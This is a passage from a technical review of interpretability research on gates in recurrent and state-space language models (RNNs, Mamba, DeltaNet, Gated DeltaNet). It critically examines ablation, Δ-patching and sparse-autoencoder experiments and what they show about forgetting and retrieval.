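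More recent work combines analysis of the whole state with interventions on single units. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate systems that jump at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing certain symbols. The simplest system had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. The networks received only random noise as input.

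The trained network had a single fixed point rather than one for each hidden state, and without noise its activity always settled there. With noise, its activity circled between two slow regions, and in each region the network produced symbols with one hidden state's probabilities. The fixed-point analysis that worked for sentiment would therefore not have revealed the switching.

Torre and colleagues traced the switching to two groups of three "kick neurons". Each group is silent while the network remains in one region. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise and eventually push one of the groups over its activation threshold, which sends the network to the other region.

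The results of the interventions closely match this account. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise that reaches them through the larger populations, the network stayed in its current region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot the other region. The same manipulations of neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

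These networks have no learned forget gates. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and Torre and colleagues describe that threshold as a gate. The case is therefore more useful as an example of good method than as evidence about forget gates. The networks also had only 150 units and performed an artificial task.

### Parity and the range of the retention factor

The equations can sometimes rule out a mechanism before anyone records the gate values. The clearest example is parity, where the network needs one state for an even number of 1s so far and another for an odd number, and must switch between them at each 1.

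Consider a linear recurrence with one channel, h_t = a·h_(t-1) + b, where a and b depend only on the current bit. If p and q are the two stored values, reading a 1 must turn p into q and q into p:

a·p + b = q

a·q + b = p

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a·(p − q) = −(p − q), so a must be −1. With p = 1 and q = −1, b is 0, and each input of 1 flips the stored sign. A retention factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the stored value but can't reverse its sign. The write can't flip the sign either, because its own sign would have to be the opposite of the state's, and the write doesn't depend on the state.

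Using more than two state values doesn't help the network on long strings. If the state starts at 0 and the input is all ones, the state after k steps is b·(1 + a + … + a^(k−1)). For a between 0 and 1, this moves steadily towards b/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and b = 1, it is 9.99973 after 100 ones and 9.99976 after 101. Eventually, rounding makes consecutive states equal, although the correct answer still alternates. With a = 1, the state counts the ones, but the count outgrows the available precision, and a later layer has to compute whether a large number is odd.

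In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and any fixed number of layers can solve parity at all lengths only if some retention matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Without one, adding layers doesn't help, because on a long string of ones the first layer's output stops changing, so the next layer receives a constant input and settles down as well. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved the result for models like Mamba, which scale each coordinate separately. Grazzi and colleagues extended it to models like DeltaNet, whose factor along the current key, 1 − β_t, lies between 0 and 1 in the usual version.

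The remedy is to widen the range. Grazzi and colleagues replaced each retention factor s in Mamba with 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, and doubled β_t in DeltaNet's overwrite term. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 symbols. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Model | Parity, factors from 0 to 1 | Parity, factors from −1 to 1 | Modular arithmetic, 0 to 1 | Modular arithmetic, −1 to 1 |
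|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.314 | 0.971 |

The sLSTM, whose gates can take its previous output as input, also scored 1.000 on parity. The difference between Mamba and DeltaNet in modular arithmetic (where results wrap around after a fixed number) fits another theorem in the same work. A negative factor lets a state alternate between two values, but counting in threes requires a rotation, which a model can't perform if it only scales each coordinate by a real number.

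A negative factor isn't enough by itself, because if a were −1 at every token, the state would also flip at zeros and would track the length of the string instead of the number of ones. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that the same layer must have both negative factors and factors that depend on the input.

A dip in a standard Mamba gate at every 1 in the input therefore can't be the step that flips a stored parity bit. The theorem covers only purely recurrent models on strings of arbitrary length, so a model with positive factors may still handle short strings, and a hybrid can use its attention layers. At up to 1.3 billion parameters, models with the wider range had similar or slightly worse validation perplexity in ordinary language modelling, although DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics.

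### Comparing designs on artificial grammars

The parity result concerns what a gate's design permits, not what a trained gate does. SelectivBench, a set of tests in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026), also addresses designs. Random rules generate sequences in which the same visible symbol can stand for several hidden states, and the model has to use context to work out which one is meant. Harder versions insert noise or rule-breaking symbols between the regular ones, which the model has to ignore.

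| Model | Accuracy, no distractors | With noise | With rule-breaking symbols | Numbers in the state, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 105,000 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 52,000 |
| Mamba | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 166,000 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 332,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 210,000 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | grows with the text |

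Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's low scores to the lack of a gate that can clear the whole state quickly. This is plausible, since gated linear attention has such gates and did better with a state half the size. They attribute Mamba's advantage over gated linear attention to Δ, which ties erasing to writing, whereas the two are independent in gated linear attention. But Mamba's state is three times as large, which could account for much of the difference.

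Bouhadjar and colleagues trained models with up to ten noise symbols between regular ones and tested them with up to 100. Gated DeltaNet and a more complex relative kept the highest accuracy, which they attribute to the overwrite, because it mixes channels of the state. That would be a reason to choose the design, but they didn't inspect the trained gates. A trained Gated DeltaNet might ignore noise by keeping β_t near 0 at noise symbols, by storing them under keys that it never reads, or by filtering them in a later layer. All three would give the same accuracy, and only the first would be visible in a plot of β_t.

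### What the successful cases have in common

The networks that researchers understand best are those for which they knew what a solution would look like before examining any unit. Subject-verb agreement requires the network to hold one feature from subject to verb, so Lakretz and colleagues could draw the ideal gate curves and compare them with the recorded ones. Counting and adding up evidence are just as easy to specify. Nobody has a comparable specification for predicting the next word of ordinary text, so it is much harder to recognise what a gate does from its values.

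The relevant part was also small: two number units and one syntax unit, one or two counting channels, one slow direction, or six kick neurons. With so few candidates, researchers could test each one or follow its connections. Ablating any single unit would not have disrupted a function spread over hundreds of channels, just as it did not disrupt number agreement in the easy sentences.

The strongest cases added an intervention with a specific expected result, such as errors only on plural subjects or a network stuck in one region. The counting and sentiment studies included no such intervention and relied on predicted patterns in states and errors. None of the studies held a forget gate at a fixed value in a trained network while leaving everything else unchanged, so even the best of them provides stronger evidence about units than about gates.

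## Intervening on gates in Mamba

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) ran the kind of test that the LSTM studies lacked. They changed Mamba's timestep Δ in selected units of trained models, and separately silenced the output of the same units. They tested Mamba-1 (the original Mamba) at 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and Mamba-2 at 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion.

They studied a rise of Δ at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), and called it the state sink. The name comes from the attention sink in Transformers, where the first token gets far more attention than its content warrants. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Mamba's gates have no such constraint, so a rise of Δ at BOS needs a different explanation.

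### Selecting units by their response to boundary tokens

Jiang and Zhang recorded the gate signal of each unit (a channel in Mamba-1 or a head in Mamba-2) before the softplus function turns it into Δ. Using 30 Wikipedia documents, they averaged the signal separately over four classes of token (BOS, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space) and subtracted the unit's average over other tokens from each. A unit responds to a class if the difference exceeds 0.5. BOS specialists respond only to BOS, dual units respond to exactly two classes, and generalists respond to three or more.

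By this rule, 19% of the channels in the smaller Mamba-1 and 29% in the larger one are BOS specialists, compared with 8% of the heads in the smaller Mamba-2 and 5% in the larger one. The larger Mamba-2 has 5,120 heads, of which 254 are BOS specialists and 1,810 are dual.

A BOS specialist may forget little at BOS. For a coordinate with A = −1 and a usual Δ of 0.01, raising the signal by 0.5 lifts Δ to 0.016, which lowers the retention factor only from 0.990 to 0.984. If the usual Δ is 1, the same rise lowers the factor from 0.37 to 0.26. Decay depends on the product of Δ and A, but the selection ignores A.

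Other ways of finding the state sink pick out mostly different units. Jiang and Zhang compared their BOS specialists with the top 10% of units on four other measures: how well the state survives over a long text, how extreme the unit's inputs are, how often the gate signal exceeds 0.7, and the learned value of A. They measured overlap as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in at least one of the two sets, and had predicted a value above 0.4 for at least three of the four measures. The reported overlap was 0.07 to 0.15 in all seven models they checked, and chance would give about 0.05. In Mamba-2, the lowest overlap (0.03 to 0.07, according to an appendix) was with the frequency of gate signals above 0.7. That measure uses the same signal as the selection of BOS specialists, but the units whose gates are often high are evidently mostly not the ones whose gates rise at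 BOS.

### Silencing channels in Mamba-1

Jiang and Zhang's main intervention, which they label "gate zero", sets a unit's output gate to zero. The label is easy to misread because the output gate doesn't control forgetting. They then measured the model's loss on the first eight tokens after BOS and on positions where the next token is a newline. As a control, they silenced random sets with the same number of units, using three sets for Mamba-1 and 30 for the main Mamba-2 comparisons.

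In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, silencing the BOS specialists raised the loss after BOS by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels did. Loss in nats uses natural logarithms, so a rise of 3.76 means the probability of the correct token falls, on a geometric average, to about 2% of its former value. The excess was the same on the Pile, a mixed collection of web text, books and code. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it was 2.13 nats on Wikipedia and 1.64 on the Pile. The selected channels clearly matter more for these predictions than random ones do.

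The layers involved changed with model size. In the small model, silencing only the first layer's specialists produced 46% of the full effect, compared with 13% in the large one.

Setting the output gate to one instead of zero did far more damage, with an excess of 26.6 nats in the small model and 19.9 in the large one on Wikipedia. Jiang and Zhang treat this as a stronger dose of the same intervention and as consistent with an effect through Mamba's selection mechanism. But a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats, so a rise of about 20 nats or more means the model has become confidently wrong. Forcing thousands of channels to stay open probably sends later layers values they never normally receive, which would break the model regardless of what those channels do.

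### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Silencing the BOS specialist heads in Mamba-2 also did more damage than silencing random heads. In the smaller model, the excess after BOS was about 1.1 nats on both text collections. In the larger model, it was 1.84 nats on Wikipedia and 2.26 nats on the Pile.

Jiang and Zhang then selected an equal number of heads by a simpler rule, taking those with the highest activation. In the larger model, only 13 of these 254 heads were also BOS specialists, about as many as two random sets of 254 would share if drawn from the model's 5,120 heads. One likely reason is that very active heads tend to respond to several token classes, which disqualifies them as BOS specialists.

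The most active heads did at least as much damage as the BOS specialists. The table gives the rise in loss on Wikipedia, in nats, beyond that from random heads. (The random sets appear to differ from those behind the figures above, so the numbers for the BOS specialists differ slightly.)

| Heads silenced | 1.3B, after BOS | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, after BOS | 2.7B, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
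| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| BOS specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that the selected set is "a circuit, not the circuit". The numbers support this, but they don't show two separate sets that do the same job, except perhaps in the last column. In the smaller model, the BOS specialists do less damage than random heads without the 11 shared heads, so the selection succeeded there only because it happened to include those 11. For tokens after BOS in the larger model, the most active heads instead lose their effect without the shared ones. The 13 shared heads add about 0.1 nats each, and the other 241 BOS specialists about 0.003 each. A small core of heads seems to account for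 much of the effect, and both selection rules also pick many heads that matter less.

This still counts against the fifth premise of the argument, that no other set of units explains the behaviour as well. Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate in tiny networks to establish non-uniqueness, but here a single alternative was enough. Jiang and Zhang recommend using the same check elsewhere, which involves selecting units by a second rule and then ablating those that only one of the rules selected. The check took them two extra runs.

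### Heads that respond alike but act differently

Jiang and Zhang measured how similarly the dual heads respond to BOS and to newlines by calculating the cosine between two lists, the heads' average gate signals at BOS and their average gate signals at newlines. The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional. It was about 0.9 for the dual heads, and the same calculation gave 0.54 for BOS specialists. The dual heads may therefore handle boundaries in general.

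The 0.9 is much less interesting when compared with other heads. Random heads from the same layers reached 0.82 to 0.86, and generalist heads reached 0.90 to 0.91 even though they weren't selected for responding to two classes. Most heads seem to have similar signals at BOS and at newlines.

The ablations also fail to support the guess. On Wikipedia text, silencing the larger model's dual heads raised the loss on newlines by 5.79 nats less than silencing random heads did, whereas silencing the BOS specialists raised it by 7.42 nats more. In the smaller model, the dual heads' difference from random heads was −1.08 nats, but it became +0.11 when the random sets excluded BOS specialists, so only the larger model's result is firm. On the Pile, silencing the larger model's dual heads raised the loss slightly more than silencing random heads did, by 0.53 nats.

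The BOS specialists also make it hard to infer a head's function from what triggers it. These heads respond to BOS and not to newlines, yet silencing them in the larger model raised the loss by 7.32 nats on newlines and 1.73 after BOS. On the Pile the order reversed, with increases of 1.64 on newlines and 2.39 after BOS. Jiang and Zhang suggest that the regular layout of Wikipedia articles links the two kinds of token.

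Silencing both groups at once in the larger model raised the loss on newlines by 9.36 nats, more than the sum of their separate effects (6.63 nats). This may be because each group partly compensates when the other is silenced, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes for backup heads in Transformers. After BOS, however, the joint increase was smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

### Changing Δ itself

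The interventions so far removed whole units. Jiang and Zhang also left the BOS specialists' output in place and changed their timestep, setting the gate signal to zero in one version and to its median in another. The table gives the total rise in loss on Wikipedia, in nats, without subtracting the effect of random units.

| Model and target | Signal set to zero | Signal set to median | Output silenced |
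|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M, after BOS | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1 130M, newline | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B, after BOS | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B, newline | 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, after BOS | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, newline | −0.08 | −0.03 | 3.74 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, after BOS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, newline | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.32 |

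Jiang and Zhang found a set of heads in Mamba-2 by looking for a rise in Δ, but the heads' effect on the loss hardly depends on that rise. Changing Δ in these heads raises the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads raises it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

Mamba-1 looks different in the first column, perhaps because "zero" means different things in the two architectures. In Mamba-1, Jiang and Zhang set Δ itself to zero, which makes the retention factor exp(0) = 1 and the write zero. Since the state starts empty, a channel with Δ = 0 at every token never stores anything. This is almost the same as silencing the channel, which would explain why the two columns are so close for tokens after BOS.

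In Mamba-2, the intervention sets to zero only the part of the signal that depends on the input. The learned bias stays, so Δ becomes softplus(bias), a constant for each head. The head still writes to its state and decays it, but at a steady rate. This fairly tests whether it matters that these heads change their Δ from token to token, but not whether decay matters, because the decay is still there.

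Comparing the median column across architectures is fairer. After BOS, it accounts for 0.30 of 3.97 nats in the small Mamba-1 and 0.39 of 1.87 in the large one. So even in Mamba-1, where the selected channels carry the effect, most of the damage probably doesn't come from losing the variation in Δ. (The 3.03 nats on newlines in the large Mamba-1 go the other way, but random channels did as much damage as the specialists or more in several of the newline comparisons.)

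Forgetting can also have little effect at the positions tested. BOS normally comes first in a text, when the state is still empty, so a high Δ there has nothing to erase and can only strengthen the write. Eight tokens later, a head with a retention factor of 0.98 per token still keeps 85% of what it wrote. If forgetting serves a purpose in these heads, its effect should appear hundreds of tokens later.

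Silencing the output, by contrast, removes too much. A Mamba head's output includes both what the head reads from its state and a direct contribution from the current token that bypasses the state. Jiang and Zhang silenced the heads in two ways and got identical numbers, so they can't tell which contribution matters, and they claim only that the effect appears at the output. They registered most of their predictions before running the experiments, but added two comparisons during revision, one between Δ and output and one between the two head sets.

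### Retrieval

Jiang and Zhang also hid a fact in about 1,000 tokens of text and tested whether the model could retrieve it. They counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer's tokens was below 3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token. The largest Mamba-1 and the largest Mamba-2 each succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none of 30 when the BOS specialists were silenced.

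Silencing a random set of the same size left all 30 successes intact in both models. But this was only one draw, so we don't know how often other random sets would cause failures. A better control silenced the same number of units per layer, chosen from those that have strong gate signals but aren't BOS specialists. In Mamba-2, silencing these heads left retrieval at 100% with 1,000 tokens and 97% with 2,000, so activity alone doesn't explain why the BOS specialists matter. In Mamba-1, the same control eliminated retrieval at both lengths, so we can't say that its BOS specialists matter more for this task than other units with strong gate signals.

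The retrieval tests silenced outputs and left Δ alone, although this is the task on which forgetting is most likely to matter.

### Does coarse gating break the link?

In Mamba-1, each channel has its own Δ, so one channel can respond to BOS and another to newlines. In Mamba-2, all channels of a head share one Δ. Jiang and Zhang conjecture that a head must then use one signal for several kinds of boundary, and that the work for each kind is spread over overlapping sets of heads. A rule that selects heads by their response to one kind of token would then find only some of these heads. More generally, they expect that response will no longer indicate function whenever a model gates more coarsely than it computes.

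They tested a rival explanation, that averaging over many channels alone accounts for the difference between Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. They put the channels of the large Mamba-1 into random groups of up to 64 and applied the selection rule to the group averages. If averaging were responsible, the groups should have resembled Mamba-2 heads. Instead, at every group size, 29% to 30% of them were BOS specialists and 28% to 30% were dual, compared with 5% and 35% in Mamba-2. So averaging doesn't explain the difference, but Mamba-2 also differs in head size, state size and possibly training data.

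The contrast that the conjecture is meant to explain is also uncertain, because Jiang and Zhang report the comparison with the most active units only for Mamba-2. We don't know whether a second set of units would do as well in Mamba-1, though the retrieval control suggests that it would, at least on that task.

A proper test would be to train two models on the same data with the same head and state sizes, one with a gate per head and one with a gate per channel, and repeat both selections in each model. Existing models allow a rougher test. If the conjecture is right, the link should not hold in Gated DeltaNet, which has one α per head, but should hold in RWKV-7, which has a retention factor per channel.

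### Channels that keep the first item

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* starts from cumulative retention rather than the response to a kind of token. Falcon Mamba (7 billion parameters) and Mamba (1.4 billion) read lists of short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then had to complete one of them. They did best on statements near the beginning and end of the list. The study's aim is to identify which channels preserve the early statements.

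For each channel, the researchers multiplied the retention factors from the second token to the end of the list. They called a channel long-term memory if more than 70% of its coordinates kept at least 0.7 of their starting content. The standard is stricter for longer lists. With four tokens per statement, a list of eight statements requires a half-life of about 60 tokens, and a list of 128 requires about 1,000. In Falcon Mamba, these channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

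The researchers then set the retention factors of these channels to zero at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels. The effect recurred in the smaller model, but with looser thresholds, which the researchers chose because they produced the largest drop. It was also weaker for lists of 32.

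Unlike the Δ tests in Mamba-2, this intervention changes forgetting directly, and it impairs the behaviour that the account predicts it should. But the control is too weak, because a random channel probably forgets quickly and would have lost the first statement by the end of the list anyway, so wiping it can't make much difference. The result therefore confirms that the model uses some of the channels that still hold early content, but not that these particular channels specialise in it. A stronger control would wipe half of the long-term channels at a time and compare the halves.

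The study also describes the intervention as blocking early information from entering the channels. Under the update rule, however, a retention factor of zero erases what a channel held before that token but still lets the channel take in information from the token itself. The channel may lose "Mike likes" and keep "Sara", and the model would then fail because it has lost the link between Mike and Sara.

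*Beyond Semantics* (2025) found a similar concentration of function using a different selection rule. It ablated the 1%, 5% or 10% of channels with the highest attribution scores for copying from earlier text. Ablating the top 5% or 10% reduced recall more than ablating the same number of random channels.

### Gates that decide whether retrieval succeeds

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found in *Beyond State Capacity* that changing Δ does have a large effect on Mamba-2. They gave two models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, a name followed by a long phonebook, then asked for that person's ten-digit number. Because the name comes first, the model has to store only one number, and each layer's state holds about a million values. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy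 on long phonebooks.

To find out whether the gates cause the difference, Yarden and colleagues used activation patching. They ran 500 phonebooks with and without the word "target" and recorded Δ at the ten digits of the right number. Each phonebook had 150 entries for one model and 400 for the other. Copying the Δ values from the run with "target" into the run without it raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with "target", and copying them the other way lowered accuracy to the level of the run without it. They also multiplied Δ at the ten digits by a constant. Large multipliers brought accuracy close to 100%, and multipliers below 1 brought it close to zero.

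This is the clearest evidence in Mamba that gate values can control a behaviour, and patching in both directions makes it unlikely that the copied values simply disrupted the model. It doesn't conflict with the small effects that Jiang and Zhang found. They changed Δ in about 5% to 8% of heads and tested predictions near boundaries, whereas Yarden and colleagues changed it in every head of every layer. Across ten tokens, that comes to 71,680 gate values in the larger model, which has 56 layers of 128 heads.

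The experiment is better evidence about writing than about forgetting. Yarden and colleagues patched no gates after the tenth digit, so the patched Δ can't directly protect the number from being forgotten over the hundreds of tokens that follow. It can write the digits more strongly and erase more of the older content. Suppose a head has A = −1 and Δ = 0.05, and we multiply Δ by 4. The write becomes four times as strong, while the share of old content kept at that token falls only from 95% to 82%. At values like these, most of the benefit comes from the stronger write.

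Yarden and colleagues don't report applying the same intervention to another entry. If the gates determine which number the model stores, raising Δ at the digits of a wrong entry should make the model answer with that entry's number. If the model performed worse without giving that number, the account would need revision.

They also investigated why the gates fail without the marker. Classifiers that read a layer's input could distinguish the right entry from the others after one or two layers with the marker, but needed nearly ten to reach their best performance without it. Classifiers that read the gate values succeeded only several layers after that. Yet the gains from patching came mostly from the early and middle layers. The gates in those layers act before their values reflect which entry is relevant, so Yarden and colleagues attribute the failure to timing rather than a lack of space.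 *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns more generally that, in pretrained models, the layer where a classifier works best can differ from the layer where ablation has the largest effect.

### A gate hierarchy that disappeared

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew a gate pattern they had reported in an earlier version of the study. They had trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily data for large US companies. In the earlier version, Δ differed between rising, falling and flat markets, and layer 2 seemed to detect crises while layers 3 and 4 seemed to filter noise. Features from the last layer also identified the market's condition perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00.

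The model's inputs included some of the variables that defined the market labels, and it was trained partly to predict those labels. Roy and colleagues removed those variables and that training objective, then repeated the analysis. The F1 score fell to 0.398, barely above the 0.364 of an untrained Mamba and below the 0.435 of a simple classifier on the raw inputs. With labels from independent sources, the average Δ lay between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and market condition. Market conditions explained 6% to 17% of the variance in a layer's average Δ, but that average differed by only about 1% between conditions, and no layer stood out.

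With A = −1, moving from 0.717 to 0.732 changes the retention factor by less than one percentage point. The values are also close to 0.693, softplus's output for an input of zero. The gates may have learned very little, which would fit the model's inability to predict returns on new data.

### Errors that ablation invites

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) studies mistakes in ablation experiments on GPT-2 small, a Transformer. Several of these mistakes apply directly to Mamba.

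One mistake is to silence the wrong part of the model. An attention layer computes the output of each head and then mixes the outputs through a matrix. To silence one head, a researcher has to set its values to zero before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed values after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution. The effects measured in the two ways were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Mamba-2 also mixes its heads through a matrix at the end of each layer, so the same mistake is possible there. "Zeroing Δ" can likewise refer to two different interventions, depending on whether Δ is zeroed before or after the bias is added.

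Another mistake is to measure an ablation's effect with a score that is already near its minimum or maximum. GPT-2 small got 99.5% on Huang's copying task and 0% on arithmetic. At 0%, no ablation can lower accuracy, and near 100%, a model can become much less confident without giving a wrong answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. In the Mamba-2 retrieval test, silencing the strongly active control heads left the success rate at 100% but raised the loss on the answer from 0.03 to 0.54 nats, so those heads did contribute something.

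Huang selected the top five heads on half of the data and tested them on the other half, against 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 sets from the same layers. Silencing the selected heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats, compared with averages of 0.029 and 0.051 for the controls, and none of the random sets matched it. The effect of silencing selected heads can change considerably on a new dataset. Jiang and Zhang selected their heads on Wikipedia, and the excess damage to newline predictions in the larger Mamba-2 fell from 7.42 nats there to 1.57 on the Pile.

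The result can also depend on the replacement value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with resampled ones. Neither Huang nor Jiang and Zhang, in the main comparisons of head sets, checked the results with resampled values.

Showing that a set of heads matters for one task in particular is the hardest part. Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to arithmetic. About 8% of random sets in the first run, and about 27% in a larger run, showed as large a difference between the tasks as the selected heads did, so the selected heads may be important for everything. The same doubt applies to the BOS specialists in Mamba-2, since silencing them harmed predictions after BOS, newline predictions and retrieval. Measuring the loss on ordinary words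 in the middle of sentences would show whether these heads have anything to do with boundaries.

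## Reading what is written into the recurrent state

None of the interventions on Mamba's gates showed what the affected heads stored. A retention factor of 0.98 preserves a name, a line number and leftover noise equally well. To find out what a head stores, researchers need tools that read or change the content. The auto-encoder study described earlier reconstructed whole passages from Mamba's state, and hidden attention shows how strongly each token contributes to an output, but neither isolates a single stored item.

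### Features with the shape of a write

Researchers who study Transformers often look for stored items with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. An entry that is active mainly at proper nouns, for example, may correspond to something the model represents. The entries are usually vectors because the activation is usually the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds its output to.

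In Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix, each token adds β_t·v_t·k_tᵀ, which stores the value v_t under the key k_t. If v_t and k_t each have 128 dimensions, this write has 16,384 entries, but 256 numbers determine all of them. If an ordinary SAE is trained on the flattened state, an element of its dictionary could be any 128 × 128 matrix and might mix many writes. Removing that element from the state wouldn't undo anything the model did at one token.

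*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses dictionaries whose entries, called atoms, all have the form v_i·w_iᵀ, where v_i acts as a value and w_i as a key. Young trained them on the states of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, as it processed 5,000 web texts. The dictionary for the main head, in layer 9, has 2,048 atoms, but only 316 were active on held-out text. Some had recognisable triggers. One fired at punctuation next to list numbers, and another on pieces of newly introduced proper nouns. Fewer than 1% of the individual atoms reappeared when Young repeated the training from other random seeds, so they are one possible way to break down the state and not necessarily the one the model uses.

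### Replacing a write

To test the atoms, Young went to positions where an atom was active and replaced the model's write to the state with that atom, scaled by its activation. He then let the model continue as usual and measured how far the final next-token probabilities moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing has changed. For comparison, he also ran the model with the write deleted, and with a random atom of the same strength in its place. The learned atom changed the probabilities less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions.

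| Layer | Median divergence with the learned atom | After deletion | With a random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

Beating deletion is a weak bar, since an atom can clear it by restoring a small part of what is missing. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the atom is still more than 70% of the median after deletion. (The absolute sizes are hard to interpret. Elsewhere Young gives medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms.)

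A bigger problem is that success hardly depends on whether the atom resembles the write it replaces. Young split the active atoms into two groups by their cosine with the model's own writes. The better-aligned group has a cosine of about 0.26, so even an ideally scaled atom captures only about 7% of the write's squared length. The other group has a cosine of about 0.01, almost at right angles to the writes. Yet the better-aligned group beat deletion 91.4% of the time and the other group 89.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. In Mamba-2, where atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of positions, the correlation between success and alignment was 0.008.

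An atom at right angles to a write can't restore what the write stored, so the 92.4% doesn't show that the atoms identify the content of individual writes. The learned directions do matter in some way, because random atoms did worse than deletion. Perhaps the learned atoms restore something general, such as the usual size of the state along its main directions.

Training the dictionary on matrix-shaped atoms also made no difference in Gated DeltaNet. An ordinary flat dictionary did equally well (91.4% against 91.3%) once Young had reduced each entry to its strongest outer product. Matrix-shaped training helped in Mamba-2, with 82.9% against 76.3% in an earlier run of the test. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the atoms beat deletion at only 48% of positions, which is no better than chance.

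### From a stored item to the next token

Young also derived a formula for how a stored item affects the model's predictions. A logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts all scores into probabilities. If someone adds a small amount ε of an atom to the state at token t_0, the logit of a given token at a later position t should change by

ε × G × (w_i·q_t) × (v_i·u)

Here G is the cumulative retention from t_0 to t, q_t is the query the head uses to read its state, and u is the candidate token's row in the output embedding, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits.

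To derive this, compare the edited run with an unedited one. The edit doesn't affect the lower layers, so this layer receives the same inputs in both runs and computes the same gates, keys and writes. When we subtract one state from the other, the writes cancel. The remaining difference D changes at each token s according to

D_s = α_s·D_(s-1)·(I − β_s·k_s·k_sᵀ)

If w_i is nearly orthogonal to all the later keys, the overwrite in the bracket barely changes D, and only the gate shrinks it. The difference at token t is then ε·G·v_i·w_iᵀ, where G = α_(t_0+1)·…·α_t. Multiplying this by the query q_t gives ε·G·(w_i·q_t)·v_i, which the output embedding converts into a change in the logit.

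Suppose ε is 1, α is 0.98 for 20 tokens, w_i·q_t is 0.5 and v_i·u is 2. Then G is 0.67 and the logit rises by 0.67, which nearly doubles the token's odds. If one of the 20 factors is 0.2 instead, as in the hypothetical full-stop head, G is 0.14 and the odds rise by only about 15%. If the query is at right angles to w_i, the logit doesn't change, whatever the gate values are. In this formula, the gate scales everything the head stored before a given token by the same amount, while the key and query determine whether an item is read and the value determines which tokens become more likely.

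This much follows from the update rule, but the last term goes straight from the head to the output, skipping the output gate, the normalisation and every later layer. Whether the rest of the model passes the effect on so simply has to be tested. Young reports a median R² of 0.98, so in the median case the formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the measured changes. The main text describes this result as involving no fitted parameters. According to an appendix, however, G also absorbs the effect of the later layers and is fitted by least squares separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token, which makes a good fit unsurprising.

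The formula did less well when Young used it to choose new writes. It predicted the direction of the change in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16. In Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, its predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average change.

Young didn't change α in any of these tests, so the tests don't measure how much the gate contributes to the prediction. One could measure this by replacing G with a constant and checking how much worse the fit gets.

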